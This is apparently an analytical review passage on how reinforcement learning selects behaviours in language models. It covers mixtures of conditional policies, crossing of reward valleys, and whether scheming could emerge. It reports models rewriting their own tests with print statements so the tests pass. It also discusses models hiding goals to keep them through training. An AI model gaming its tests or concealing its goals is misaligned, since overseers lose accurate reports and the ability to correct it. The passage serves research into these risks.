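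This training shows that an exploit can start as an accident and later come with deliberate reasoning, but because it was supervised, it doesn't show selection by reward. Accidental exploits also made the frequency of exploits hard to forecast. The group estimated it by starting the model off with reasoning about cheating, and the early estimates were too low by factors of hundreds to about 100,000.

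A later clarification of the behavioural selection model explains why motives matter even if reward can't distinguish them. Two language models that behave identically in training may act very differently afterwards, when one can gain power and the other only cares about passing tests. The clarification also accepts the important objection that the selection model leaves out reflection. An AI system that thinks about its own goals might change them without any difference in reward, and this could even be the main source of its motives. A theory of selection during training would also miss changes that happen after training, when systems that share ideas or keep memories could alter one another's goals, much as people do through culture.

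### Mixtures of conditional policies

Barzdukas and colleagues turned a special case of the behavioural selection model into equations and experiments. They write the model as a mixture of N fixed policies:

π(y|x) = Σ w_i π_i(y|x)

Here π_i(y|x) is the probability that policy i gives answer y to prompt x, and w_i is the policy's weight. Each policy can behave differently on different kinds of prompt. If a softmax sets the weights, ordinary gradient training changes them according to the equation given earlier for answer types, with policies in place of types. The reward r_i is policy i's average reward over all training prompts. They prove that the weight of every policy with less than the highest average reward approaches zero.

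This changes the prediction about exploits. When each prompt has a separate population, an exploit cannot displace a more common honest answer that earns the same reward. In the mixture model, an exploit that works on every prompt earns an average reward of 1, while a policy of honest attempts earns only its average pass rate. The exploit therefore eventually takes over, even on prompts that the model could often solve honestly. A real network probably lies between these extremes, because part of what it learns is specific to a prompt and part is shared.

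In the earlier Alice-and-Bob experiment, Alice's share of the answers doubled but accuracy on the trained questions did not, because the researchers measured accuracy only on the most probable answer. In preliminary runs with random sampling, accuracy did double, from 30% to 60%.

A larger experiment had six question labels, A to F, and 20 policies, each of which answered questions with three of the labels and refused the rest. After supervised training on all 20 policies, reinforcement learning used only questions labelled A, D or F. The probability of the one policy that answered all three rose to nearly 1. Accuracy reached about 60% on those labels and fell to zero on the others, although the questions came from the same set.

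In a third experiment, the labels were years. One policy answered questions up to 2024, another up to 2025 and a third up to 2026, and each refused questions about later years. The training examples mixed these policies in proportions of 80%, 15% and 5%. Reinforcement learning on 2025 questions raised the second policy's share to 81%, and further training on 2026 questions raised the third's to 96%. Accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero because no policy in the mixture answered them.

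The first round of training also offers some evidence on whether equally rewarded types keep their proportions. The second and third policies both answer 2025 questions, so they earn the same reward. If they began in the 3-to-1 ratio of the training examples, neutral competition would leave the second with at most 75%. Its share was 81%, which weakly suggests that training favoured the more common policy, but supervised training may have changed the starting ratio.

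These experiments show that good training results can hide bad behaviour elsewhere. The researchers built the conditional policies into small models, so the experiments do not measure how often this happens naturally. The effect also appeared in versions with other models and without policy names. In one of these versions, the policies reasoned in English and Chinese, and a few answers did not follow the pattern.

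### Crossing a loss of reward

Some useful traits need two changes that are each harmful alone. Biologists call this a fitness valley, and small populations can sometimes cross one by drift. In a population of 16, Kimura's formula gives a single mutant with a 5% disadvantage a 2.7% chance of taking over, compared with 6.3% for a neutral mutant. In a population of 160, the disadvantaged mutant's chance is about 1 in 85 million. Once the first change is common, the second can appear alongside it.

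By the same formula, drift can carry a policy across a very small loss of reward but is very unlikely to carry it across a visible one. With G = 16 rollouts and a step size η of 0.1, drift matters when the average loss of advantage is below about η/G, or 0.006. A behaviour that starts at 1% and loses 0.1 has less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of taking over. If the behaviour affects every prompt in a batch of 1,024 rollouts, the threshold falls to about 0.0001.

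A policy could also avoid the loss of reward by sampling all the parts in one rollout. If two independent parts each appear in 1% of rollouts, they appear together once in 10,000 rollouts, and 1,024 rollouts per step give an even chance of seeing the pair within seven steps. Reaching an even chance takes about 680 steps with three parts and about 68,000 with four.

Reinforcing one rollout that contains both parts isn't enough, because the policy also learns from the many rollouts with only one part. Suppose the first part lowers reward by c on its own but raises it by g together with a second part, which appears with probability b. On average, selection favours the first part only if bg > (1 − b)c, or b > c/(c + g). If c equals g, the second part must already appear more than half the time. If c is a tenth of g, it must appear more than about 9% of the time.

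Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, observed what looks like a crossing when they let two small models rewrite the tests for their own programs. In roughly the first ten steps, the models often rewrote the tests but included checks that their own programs failed. Rewriting then declined while the models tried to solve the problems properly. After about step 25, the models began rewriting tests successfully by using print statements in place of checks, and this behaviour became dominant. Both models followed this pattern in five repeated runs.

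They suggest that honest attempts during the decline helped the model find a better exploit. A simpler explanation is that the working version of the exploit was present from the start but rare, and kept growing while selection removed the failed version. In that case, no lower-reward intermediate had to spread. Their other results show the effect of competition. On easier problems, one of the models never returned to rewriting, and limiting the number of correct solutions that could contribute to an update made the return happen sooner.

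Golechha and colleagues report an even larger dip. In some long runs, a model learned an exploit, its reward collapsed almost to zero, and it then learned the exploit again. A policy can therefore pass through very low reward and recover. The researchers have no explanation for the collapse, which may have been an instability in training rather than drift.

### Whether scheming could arise this way

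Scheming means behaving well in training to keep goals that training would otherwise change. It seems to need several parts: a goal that extends beyond the current task, knowledge of how training works, the inference that good behaviour protects the goal, and a tendency to act on that inference. A model with only the goal might neglect its task and lose reward. None of the experiments on exploits tested whether a policy can acquire all the parts of a behaviour when having only some of them lowers its reward, so the rest of this argument is conjecture.

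The strongest argument that training could cross a loss of reward is that the loss may be tiny or absent. A model could learn about training from ordinary text, and planning ahead is useful in many tasks, so selection may favour some parts of the behaviour for other reasons. Under pass-or-fail scoring, a model that wastes a few sentences on an unrelated goal but still gets the right answer receives full reward. Training on many prompts could then make the parts common separately, until one rollout combines them.

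The first argument against fine-tuning crossing a loss of reward is that it has no separate lineage to preserve an intermediate behaviour that lowers reward. In a biological population, the carriers of a first mutation form such a lineage, which can keep the mutation for generations while a second one arises. In fine-tuning, one set of weights produces both good and bad answers, and each update that penalises the intermediate behaviour makes the whole policy less likely to show it. Even evolution strategies merge their copies of the model after every step. The behaviour can remain at a low probability, but nothing protects it from the next update.

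A more basic difficulty is that scheming would earn no more reward in training than sincere good behaviour, because the two produce the same answers. Once a biological population has crossed a fitness valley, selection favours the new form because it is fitter than the original. A policy that moved from sincere good behaviour to scheming would have no such advantage, and the extra reasoning about training might even make its answers less accurate.

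The argument is different if the model already has another goal that lowers its reward. Hiding that goal then avoids the loss, so each step towards concealment can increase reward, without an intermediate stage where reward falls. Losing the goal would also avoid the loss, so scheming is not the only possible result. Which one training favours would depend on how often the policy already produces each, and on how training on other prompts changes them. If the model influences which answers it samples, it also influences which behaviours training can select.
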